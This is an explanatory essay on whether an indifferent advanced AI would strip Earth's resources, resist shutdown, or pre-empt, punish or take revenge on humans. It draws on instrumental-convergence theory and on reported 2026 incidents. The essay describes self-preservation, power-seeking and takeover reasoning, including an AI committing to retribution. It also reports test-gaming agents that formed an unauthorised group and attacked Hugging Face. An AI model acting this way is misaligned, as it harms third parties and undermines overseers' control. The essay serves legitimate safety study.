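# Instrumental reasons for an advanced AI to stay on Earth or to retaliate against humans

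## What the question asks and what it assumes

An artificial intelligence (AI) that can out-think and out-build people might have goals that do not involve them. Since the 2000s, writers on AI safety have asked what such a system would do with the Earth and the people on it. It might take the planet apart for materials, attack anyone able to interfere with it, punish those who tried in order to deter others, or leave. The debate is mostly about how useful matter, energy, continued operation and security from rivals would be as means to an unrelated goal, and how the system's efforts to get them would affect everyone else.

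Popular treatments tend to follow one of two pictures. One comes from the film *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, in which an American defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators try to shut it down, and it starts a nuclear war. In the second film, Skynet fires on Russia because the Russian counter-strike will hit the United States, where its operators are. The story leaves open whether Skynet attacks to defend itself, to remove a future threat or to get even. This raises the question of whether a machine would gain anything by hurting people who had moved against it, or whether the screenwriters just gave it a human desire for revenge.

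In the other picture, the machine leaves Earth. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the mathematical physicist Tipler (2015) argues that humans and AIs have nothing to fight over, because humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs can live almost anywhere and so "will leave the Earth, and never look back". In a keynote address that TelecomTV's *Moonshot* covers, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber said that most resources lie in space and not in the "thin film of biosphere", and that the Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The economics blogger Noah Smith applies the same idea to policy. In an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), he proposes speeding up the development of outer space so that people and machines compete less for scarce resources.

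The question is whether having somewhere better to go gives an AI a reason to leave Earth alone. In the *Transcript* of a Bankless podcast Q&A, the hosts ask Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, why an AI could not just leave Earth and ignore us. He replies that it could if it wanted to, but that an AI which used up the readily accessible energy on the Earth's surface on its way out could colonise the universe "slightly" earlier. Whether so small a gain could decide what happens to Earth depends on whether the AI's goals give it any reason to spare the planet.

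### Means that serve almost any end

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to reach a final goal. For example, farmers make a great deal of silage, which is fermented grass, to feed cattle that people then eat. People don't eat silage themselves, so it is an instrumental goal, and a good dinner is roughly the final goal. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* gives this example along with pit mines and satellites. Humans didn't evolve to like what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig there anyway.

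The claim that very different machines would share instrumental goals goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include improving themselves, guarding their goals against change, protecting themselves, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot cannot play chess when switched off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown, and to break into other machines and copy itself there. Its goal concerns only chess, so nothing in that goal would stop the robot from hurting people to get more space, time, energy and matter.

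The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence: the claim that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals. As Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, has it, some instrumental goals raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five:

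- self-preservation, because an agent that is still around later can go on working for its goal;
- goal-content integrity, because an agent whose final goal changes will stop working for the present one;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning makes for better decisions;
- technological perfection, because better tools get more out of the same inputs;
- resource acquisition, because nearly every project needs matter and energy.

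Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without feeling an urge to, because not filing would cause trouble that gets in the way of nearly everything else they want. An AI could have the same kind of reason to keep running.

The two lists differ slightly on whether an AI would correct its own irrationalities. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to do so wherever this took little enough effort, because others could exploit them. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles. Bostrom saw no general reason to expect such corrections, since an agent that does not expect to meet a clever exploiter loses little by being somewhat incoherent.

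They agree on resources, the entry that bears most directly on the Earth. Even a modest goal may set no limit on how much an AI uses. Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using matter and energy to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but if using the resources has no downside for the AI and it has no better use for them, stopping is never the better choice. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson quotes the better-known version from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the observable universe into paperclips.

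The instrumental convergence thesis is weaker than many retellings of it. It identifies reasons that hold across many goals, but other reasons can outweigh them. Bostrom says gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for some agents, such as those without technology that makes it easy and those whose equally powerful rivals have already claimed the resources. He also says we can predict that agents will pursue these instrumental goals, but not the particular plans they will follow. Later researchers have proved versions of the thesis for simple mathematical models.

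Evidence from working systems has come more slowly. Thompson cites several studies from 2023 to 2025 in which rudimentary AI systems pursued such subgoals or showed an interest in them. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, reported on about 1,200 OpenAI agents that had set up an unauthorised message board during a test of hacking skill. Hundreds of them then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast the following month that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group, not because a specific plan required it. That is close to what Omohundro described. But the episode is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do with a planet, because these agents were trying to do well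 on a test over a few days.

### The kind of AI in question

The question assumes an AI that pursues goals over time. A program that answers one query and stops has no later work to protect, so most of the list above does not apply to it. The question also assumes an AI that can act on the world through machines it controls or people who do what it asks.

The remaining assumption concerns what the AI cares about. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its developers intended. This includes an AI that cares about people in a warped way and locks them indoors to keep them safe. Thompson uses the word more narrowly, for an AI that gives human welfare zero weight. A more exact term is "indifferent", which means that the AI's final goals give no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans. The arguments about Earth usually assume an indifferent AI, and anyone who assumes a kinder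 or crueller one has to explain where the kindness or cruelty came from.

Tipler would not grant the assumption. He thinks that AIs will be "born" with a non-violent scientific attitude, because technical progress depends on the free and peaceful exchange of ideas. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis points the other way. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, in which case nobody can infer gentleness from intellect. The thesis is about what is possible, though, and Bostrom notes that it does not show how easy any particular combination would be to build. So indifference is a premise and not a finding. A good deal hangs on it, since Yudkowsky himself agrees that an AI which cared about people by "a very tiny fraction" would spare them. (He thinks that instilling a tiny amount of care is as hard as instilling the whole.)

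Takeover means AI systems seizing effectively all power from humans without their agreement. It does not necessarily involve killing them, just as a coup does not necessarily involve killing a country's population. An AI's patience is measured by its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. If each step is a year, a reward a century away keeps about 37% of its value with a factor of 0.99, but less than 0.003% with a factor of 0.9.

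Bostrom shows that an impatient AI can still have reason to spread through space, even though the rewards come late. If the AI considers launching a probe a hundred million years from now, it discounts the resources the launch would use by the same factor as the resources the probe would bring in, so the launch can still be worthwhile when the time comes. The discount factor matters when the AI would give something up at one time and gain at another, as when it could take everything people own today or let them go on producing and take some of their output every year.

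### Four routes to harm

An AI's use of resources could harm people as a by-product. Suppose an AI sets off an industrial expansion, rapidly building and running its own mines, factories, power plants and computers, and the waste heat ruins the world's farmland. People would starve even though harming them was no part of the AI's plan. Greater resources elsewhere would not necessarily prevent this. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere instead of having to choose between them.

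Pre-emption is harming someone first because of what they are expected to do. In the same essay's example, people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first even if the people are not. An AI that expected this might destroy every factory that makes advanced computer chips. That would be incapacitation, which means removing someone's ability to act, whether or not they are hurt. A reason to pre-empt is therefore not always a reason to kill, although the essay argues that killing people may be easier than protecting all of the AI's infrastructure from them.

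Neither route needs any hostility. A farmer who shoots a fox before lambing has nothing against foxes.

Retaliation differs from both because it is harm done in response to something the target did. Punishment is retaliation that aims to change the later behaviour of the target or of onlookers. For example, an AI might black out a city whose government had tried to shut it down, and announce the reason so that other governments would leave it alone. If a believable threat of the blackout had prevented the attempt, that would have been deterrence. Carrying out such a threat has drawbacks for whoever made it and does not undo the attack, so the threat may require commitment, which means binding oneself now to a later act that one might not otherwise choose. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a way for an AI to do this. The AI would rewrite its utility function, the rule by which it scores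 outcomes, to value retribution against anyone who harms it, even when retribution leaves it worse off, and then let others see the change.

Revenge is retaliation wanted for its own sake. For example, an AI would be taking revenge if it had already taken over and had nothing left to fear, but still hunted down the engineers who once tried to turn it off. The desire for revenge is a form of spite, which means wanting, for its own sake and at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want.

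The reason for revenge is harder to remove than the reasons for the other three. Cheaper energy elsewhere can remove the reason for by-product harm. Pre-emption has no point once people can no longer interfere, and punishment has none if nobody will ever learn of it. An agent could still want revenge after all of these changes, because revenge is the only one of the four that it wants as an end. Skynet's missiles count as pre-emption if it fired them to stop the shutdown, and as revenge only if it would have fired them even if humans could not shut it down.

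An indifferent AI therefore cannot want revenge, because wanting particular people to suffer means caring what happens to them. But Shulman's case shows how such an AI could come to want it. If the AI wrote retribution into its goals for purely strategic reasons, it would afterwards want retribution for its own sake and would no longer be indifferent.

### What it would mean for an AI to leave

Bostrom points out that software agents can easily switch bodies or make exact duplicates of themselves, so preserving any one physical copy need not matter much to them. Such an agent has reason to ensure that its goal continues to be pursued, and many copies in different places can do that better than one. Both popular pictures instead treat the machine as a body that is in one place at a time.

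The copies still need hardware to run on. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that no digital realm exists apart from physical infrastructure, and that even an AI with purely digital goals has uses for processors, power and cooling. "Stay or leave" is therefore a question about where an AI puts its machines, and it can put them in more than one place. An older prediction by a writer named Platt, in a collection at Elon University, correctly allows for this by saying that robots looking for cheap energy and raw materials would move *some* of their operations off the planet. Tipler, by contrast, compares the AIs' departure to early humans leaving the East African Rift Valley, and asks whether anyone wants to go back. But by his own account only "almost all" of us left, and millions of people live in the valley today.

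An AI might also keep machines in places it doesn't value for their own sake. Bostrom considers a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet, and finds that it would still have reason to gather resources from far beyond it, to build computers for planning and to defend the planet. Similarly, an AI with no interest in the Earth for its own sake might build a Dyson swarm, a mass of solar collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light, and still keep its mines on Earth running as long as their output was worth more than the resources needed to run them.

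## Why a large universe does not by itself protect Earth

Tipler and Schmidhuber are right that nearly all the matter and energy an AI could use lies somewhere other than Earth. This would protect people if the AI stopped collecting once it had plenty, or if it could only work in one place at a time. The argument that Earth is in danger anyway has four premises:

1. More resources always serve the AI's goal at least slightly better.
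2. Earth's resources yield more than they cost to take.
3. Nothing in the AI's goals gives it a reason to leave them alone.
4. The AI is able to take them.

If all four are true, the AI takes Earth's resources. None of the four depends on how much matter and energy exists elsewhere, so a large universe doesn't change the conclusion. *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to how people have treated chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are endangered, although hardly anyone wants them dead and some people work hard to protect them. Humans already have plenty of land, but they can keep it and clear the forest too.

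The debate is mostly about the first three premises, since everyone in it is discussing an AI powerful enough to take what it wants.

### A universe divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) used a mathematical model to test several claims, including Tipler's prediction. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

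In their model the universe consists of regions, and each region is in some state. Earth could be one region, with "covered in forest" and "covered in solar panels" among its possible states. Time passes in steps. At each step the agent divides its stock of resources among the regions and picks an action in every one of them. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it has put there. Its actions change the region's state, and they can use up resources or produce new ones. Technology counts as a resource too, so a working rocket makes actions possible in regions that the agent could not reach before. In the end the agent halts everywhere, and it values the result as a sum over the regions:

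U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ(sᵢ) is how much the agent values that state. The agent follows whichever possible plan gives the highest total.

An agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same number for every state the region could be in. The only reason it could have to act there is to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it needs some resources to get started but later produces more than it used. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later collect more than that.

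Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region that contains a cheap lunch. If the agent's best plan for everywhere else leaves enough idle resources to start the lunch, taking it never lowers the total, so at least one of the agent's best plans takes it. Another plan that leaves the region alone might be equally good. Under the stronger theorem, every best plan takes resources from the region if those resources would let the agent reach a higher total than it could reach outside the region without them.

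An agent that cares slightly about what happens in the region may still take resources from it. Let u be the utility the agent can get outside the region without the region's resources, and let Δu be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. The agent still takes the resources if they let it get more than u + Δu outside. For example, suppose it can get 100 without the resources and 103 with them. It takes them if Δu is 2, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will if Δu is 5.

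These theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something, which could be as little as one solar farm in the Sahara. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy case called the Bit Universe to show a region being emptied. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit gives the agent one unit of energy, which it can use to flip another bit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. If there are enough 0s left to flip elsewhere, it burns every bit, or all but one, in a region it doesn't value. In a region it does value, it turns as many bits as it can into 1s and burns the rest. In both cases, anyone who lived there and liked the old pattern loses it.

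Even if more energy lies elsewhere and computers are easier to cool in space, under the model Tipler would still have to show that taking Earth's resources as well would use up more resources than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible, since a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries about 100 million joules in living matter. They similarly conclude that the agent would cooperate only as long as cooperation brought in more than taking the resources would.

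But the model leaves out most of the drawbacks that taking Earth's resources might have. The agent knows how every plan will turn out, so it never takes a risk. It acts in all regions at once, so working on Earth never distracts it from anything else. Only the final state counts, so delay doesn't matter. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves acknowledge that no real system can maximise perfectly, that real regions have no sharp borders, and that the model handles rivals only by assuming that the agent can predict them. Their theorems show that an indifferent agent has no reason to hold back when taking resources is safe and brings a net gain, but they don't establish that Earth's resources meet those conditions.

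### Seventy-seven dollars

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky compares Earth's sunlight to a small part of a billionaire's fortune. A superintelligence that built a shell of solar collectors around the Sun would have to leave a hole in it to keep Earth lit, giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of that is $77.18. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not give up Earth's sunlight just because it has so much more, as Arnault would not give someone $77 just because he has $170 billion.

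Yudkowsky's analogy refutes the narrow claim that superintelligences will leave humanity alone because the solar system is large, even if they don't care about humanity at all. He blames supporters of faster AI development for spreading this claim. Arnault's wealth makes a $77 gift cheap for him, but it doesn't give him a reason to make one. Even if he spent his money at random, any particular person would be unlikely to get $77, because he could afford fewer than three billion such gifts and there are far more than three billion things he could spend $77 on.

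The analogy leaves open whether the AI would want to spare Earth. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he says that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie "if he wanted to". He rejects, on separate grounds, the idea that humans could trade for the sunlight. He adds that an AI that did want to keep people alive would hardly need a large solar system to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The size of the solar system therefore matters much less than what the AI wants.

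Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent AI would come to want the right things. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* describes an argument by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals at least as well as people can, and would see that making paperclips is not a worthwhile way to spend eternity. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and to evidence may be so closely connected that a system can't easily have one ability without the other. Dung replies that a system can understand morality without being moved by it. A paperclip maximiser might write excellent ethics papers and still have no reason to change its goal, because changing it would mean fewer paperclips.

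Olle Häggström has constructed a more ambitious argument from three views: there are objective moral truths, we can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. Together they seem to imply that a superintelligence must be moral. Dung accepts all three for the sake of argument but denies that this follows. People who believe that moral judgement always motivates accept that someone can speak fluently about right and wrong and feel nothing, but they say such a person isn't making real moral judgements. Dung finds it "not comforting" that they would say the same of a machine that announced "killing is wrong" and went on turning people into paperclips.

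Dung also has some evidence from AI research. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, can make a system very good at earning almost any reward, including a pointless one. Game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles because circling earned points. The much broader abilities of a superintelligence might still come only from certain kinds of reward, and Dung leaves that question open. The premise that nothing in the AI's goals would protect Earth therefore has some support but is not proven.

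### Goals that run out

The premise that more is always better looks false for many human goals. You would fight for air if your scuba gear failed, but you probably don't keep a growing stockpile of oxygen at home. An AI might likewise get all it wanted from one nuclear power station and stop there.

*If Anyone Builds It* replies that an AI with hundreds of preferences still has a use for the rest of the universe if it can fully satisfy all but one of them. An AI that is never quite certain it has succeeded can also always use a few more resources to check, as Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips does. Even an AI that only wanted to paint one car red and keep it red for ever could go on building defences around it, in case aliens came to paint it blue in a few million years.

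This reply is a strong argument against the hope that a complicated set of goals could be fully satisfied by chance, although it is weaker as a prediction about people. An AI with hundreds of preferences is more likely to have one that can never be fully satisfied, but also more likely to have one that concerns humans. It will use the universe to pursue its last unsatisfied preference only if none of its other preferences conflict with doing so.

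A goal confined to one place gives even less protection. In the region model, an AI that cares only about a crater on the Moon is indifferent to every other region, so the theorems apply to all of them, including Earth. If the place it cares about is Earth, it will rearrange Earth to suit its goal. A goal that must be met quickly gives more protection. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Collecting resources or inventing new technology would delay the delivery.

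An AI's goal may have a value with a ceiling that the AI approaches but never reaches. Suppose an AI with R units of resources values its situation at 1 − 1/R. With 1,000 units, it is at 0.999, and one more unit would add about a millionth. More is still better, so the premise is true, but a small drawback or danger would easily outweigh that gain. Economists call a scale with a ceiling bounded utility. An AI with bounded utility that is already near its ceiling has much less to gain from Earth than one that wants as many paperclips as possible.

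One of Yudkowsky's two main replies to the hope for an easygoing AI is that developers would replace it. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call this a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, its competitors would continue. These companies are selling AI that can cure cancer, and an AI that gives up easily will not do that. As an early sign of such persistence, he points to a hacking test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The program it was supposed to attack had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found a way to start the program itself and got the answer out of it.

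This is a good reason to expect that *some* AI will be tireless, which is enough for his argument. It is less convincing once a contented AI has taken over, because developers cannot replace it and it might well stop them from building a more ambitious one.

The other reply is that a contented AI, which accepts any plan that is good enough, might build a machine that does as much as possible, because that plan is good enough too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point about "satisficing", Herbert Simon's word for settling on the first option that passes a threshold. But the argument shows only that such an AI might build the machine, not that it would. Many other plans also pass the threshold, and most of them don't involve creating something that could turn against the AI that made it. Yudkowsky thinks that contentment is unlikely to last if nothing maintains it, and that a goal covering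 the whole world is simpler to specify than one neatly limited in space, time and effort. He mentions these arguments with some reluctance, and the essay does not develop them into a proof.

### What the theorems about power establish

A more general way to test whether resources are useful for most goals is to consider every possible goal and count how many they help with. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does this for Markov decision processes, a standard model in AI research. Such a process has a finite number of states and actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another when the agent acts. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions so as to collect as much reward as possible, with later rewards reduced by the agent's discount factor, γ.

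Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as its ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their formula, the power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s under a given reward function R, and the average runs over many reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't affect. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

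For example, suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average, so the dead end has a power of 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state can pick the one with the higher reward. The higher of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so its starting state has a power of 2/3. Having more options gives the agent more power, even though nobody has specified what it wants.

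The main theorem covers choices where one branch contains a copy of the other plus something extra. Swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that makes the smaller branch best into one that makes the larger branch best. Most reward functions therefore favour the larger branch. Being switched off is often a dead end, so most reward functions favour staying on. If the agent maximises its average reward over the long run, most reward functions favour choices that keep more final states within reach.

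The theorem has strict conditions. It covers only optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to extend it to policies that real systems learn. They make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. "Most reward functions" means most of the possible ones, which may differ from those developers will build. It is also not obvious how to apply the theorem to Earth. An AI that stripped the planet would gain energy to do more elsewhere, but it would permanently lose every future in which Earth has a living biosphere. Applying the theorem would require showing that the futures available after stripping the planet include a copy of those available after sparing it.

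In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow raises the more basic objection that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their plans, but few try to make a billion, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. To predict what an AI will do, you need to know what drawbacks getting the resources would have for it, what could go wrong and what else it could be doing. You can't assume the drawbacks will be small for a superintelligence, because they depend on what it wants, and nobody knows that.

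Gallow then does his own version of the count, imagining a superintelligence called Sia with random desires. Every complete way the world could go gets a random score, on the same scale as the others and independently of them. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With three or more options, some can be more likely than others to be her favourite, but each of three options has at least a 25% chance, and each of four has at least 12.5%.

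He does find that Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards options that could give her more choices later. The last bias resembles the result of Turner and colleagues. For example, suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. She has an even chance of preferring today's prize to any particular later prize, but she is unlikely to prefer it to all of them, so she usually waits.

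But a bias towards later choices does not always favour survival. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can either end the game safely or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. If her desires are random, she will usually play the round. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. He also warns against inferring "likely" from "more likely". People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will say either.

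Gallow's result depends heavily on the scores being independent. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi presumably wants them calculated whether or not it has taken Earth apart. But under random sampling, how much Sia likes a trillion digits on a stripped Earth is independent of how much she likes a trillion digits on an intact one. Few goals that a developer would try to train into a system have this kind of independence. For goals with more structure, extra computers usually do help.

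The two papers also make different assumptions about the AI's preferences. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the AI is indifferent to Earth, while a randomly chosen Sia almost never is, because she has some preference about everything. Gallow objects that their model, like that of Turner and colleagues, leaves out preferences the AI might have about its own actions, such as not wanting to interrupt its calculations to collect atoms. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats indifference as certain, but it is less reassuring for people on Earth, since an AI with a preference about the planet may not want it to stay as it is.

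Other philosophers also see limits in the argument from convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that the argument contains some truth but may have limited predictive value. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with nation states, which want power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, partly because they may care at least modestly about people in other countries. How much an AI wants resources matters as well as whether it wants them.

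### When a small gain is worth a risk

The region model's most obvious omission is danger to the AI. People might fight back, or a rushed project might wreck the AI's machines.

Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of resources and values them in proportion to their amount. Earth would add one unit, so the fractional gain, f, is 0.001. Suppose trying to take Earth carries a probability q of losing everything. The AI then expects to end up with 1,000 × (1 + f) × (1 − q) units if it tries, and 1,000 if it doesn't. Trying is worthwhile if (1 + f)(1 − q) is greater than 1. When f and q are small, this requires f to be greater than roughly q.

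If q, the chance of disaster, is 0.0005, the AI expects to end up with about 1,000.5 units by taking Earth, so it does. If q is 0.002, or one in 500, it expects only about 999 units from taking Earth and leaves it alone. The AI cares nothing about people in either case, and its decision changes only because the risk is higher.

This gives Tipler's argument a better form. The more an AI already has elsewhere, the less Earth adds by comparison, and the smaller the risk needed to deter the AI from taking it. A large universe can therefore help to protect Earth, but only if taking Earth is dangerous. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who commented on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by roughly one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. On those figures, even a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything would outweigh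 the gain. But he also thought that a fairly advanced civilisation could, with few resources, reduce the danger from humans to far below one in a billion, and the rule then compares two tiny numbers that nobody can measure.

Three things can change the answer:

- Leaving people alone may also be dangerous, because they could build a rival AI. If the chance of losing everything that way is p, taking Earth pays when f is greater than roughly q − p.
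- If the AI's utility is bounded, f has to measure the gain in utility and not in resources. In the earlier example, one extra unit on top of 1,000 was worth about a millionth. Any risk much above one in a million would then be too high, where an AI that valued resources in proportion would accept almost one in a thousand.
- A young AI has nothing elsewhere. Its first factories will probably be on Earth, where Earth's resources are a large part of everything it can reach. f is then large, and the AI may accept a serious risk.

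The last of these is the most worrying for people who rely on the size of the universe to protect Earth. An AI could do most of the damage while it was still getting started, even if it later owned so much that Earth was hardly worth taking. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a similar point that even an AI that only ever wants a few solar systems has to start from Earth.

### Harm without hostility at Hugging Face

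In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, AI systems harmed a company they apparently had nothing against. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 7 to 13 July. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat on OpenAI's hacking test had been given tasks that flaws in the test made impossible. Within hours they could produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so they wanted to know more about it.

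According to METR, that seems to have been the main motive for the attack, more than stealing the answers. About 700 agents took part. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), confirms in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that learning how the scorer worked was the most common reason the agents gave for joining. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared equipment and passwords. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place the check the agents feared, so they could have passed with the answers they already had.

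This supports part of the argument about Earth. Hugging Face was a third party that might have had something useful, and the agents attacked it without any sign of ill will. Their goal of passing a test sounds easy to satisfy, but they kept going because they were uncertain whether they had done enough. According to the red-car argument, this is how a modest goal leads to immodest behaviour. Hundreds of agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

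One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot", but there are reasons to be careful about applying its lessons to stronger systems. One internal OpenAI model, which the company described as highly persistent, did most of the work in the attack, so the behaviour may reflect how OpenAI trained that model more than anything about goals in general. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. The evidence about motives is also imperfect. It comes from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, which were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

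The agents also had very little to lose. An agent with an impossible task would fail anyway, so even a small chance of passing justified almost any risk to its run. Some agents deliberately gave up their own chances of passing to get information for the others. An AI that already controlled mines and power stations would have much more to lose by attacking someone. It might be more cautious than these agents, or it might be strong enough not to need caution.

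## How long an AI would need humans, and whether it would trade with them

At present, self-preservation gives an AI a strong reason not to harm people, as well as the more commonly discussed reason to harm them, which is that they might try to switch it off. People run the power stations, make the chips and replace the broken parts, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running too. According to Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, AIs would have to be able to sustain themselves before killing the last person, or they would not survive either.

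This protection lasts only as long as the AI depends on humans. After that, it would need another reason to keep them around, and the usual suggestion is trade.

### What keeps a data centre running

A data centre needs constant electricity and cooling, and technicians to replace failed parts. Robots are only starting to take over the technicians' work. Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat hardware, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). tbreak adds that the robots are slower than people, have trouble with cables on the floor, and need someone to open doors for them and guide them between buildings. One worker thought a robot that could swap cables successfully might take over up to 80% of some of the workload. Operators in general are more doubtful. In a 2025 Uptime survey cited by IEEE Spectrum, only one in five saw AI as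 a way to reduce staffing.

The work outside the building is much harder to automate. Chips eventually fail, and an AI that wants to run more copies of itself needs more of them. Someone has to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and put up buildings and power plants for the finished chips. Each step depends on its own chain of suppliers.

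In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars, adds that their work is spread across the world. People climb telephone poles to replace cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. If a chip needs something from a mine in Chile and robots can do 99% of the work there, somebody still has to be in Chile to do the rest.

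Lee also doubts that an AI would know enough. Suppose everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on this knowledge by then, since automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

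This industry exists only on Earth. An early AI could perhaps send a copy of itself into space, but the copy couldn't get new chips there. The AI would also need more than a few living people, because making chips depends on a working world economy, and a large war or a collapse in trade could cut off the supply. A nuclear war like the one Skynet starts in the Terminator films would be disastrous for an AI that still needed Taiwanese engineers.

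### When machines could do without people

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. In January 2026 she thought AIs might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a less than 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

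Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about robots. Lee thinks that robot bodies are far from good enough, especially the hands, which need fine touch to pick something up without crushing it. He worries even more about repairs, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a human body, which can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Cotra thinks the bigger problem is that today's robots have bad "brains", which better AI would fix.

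In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) agrees with Cotra on this. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld using a hook with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Binder argues that if people can do skilled work with such crude equipment, a capable AI could too.

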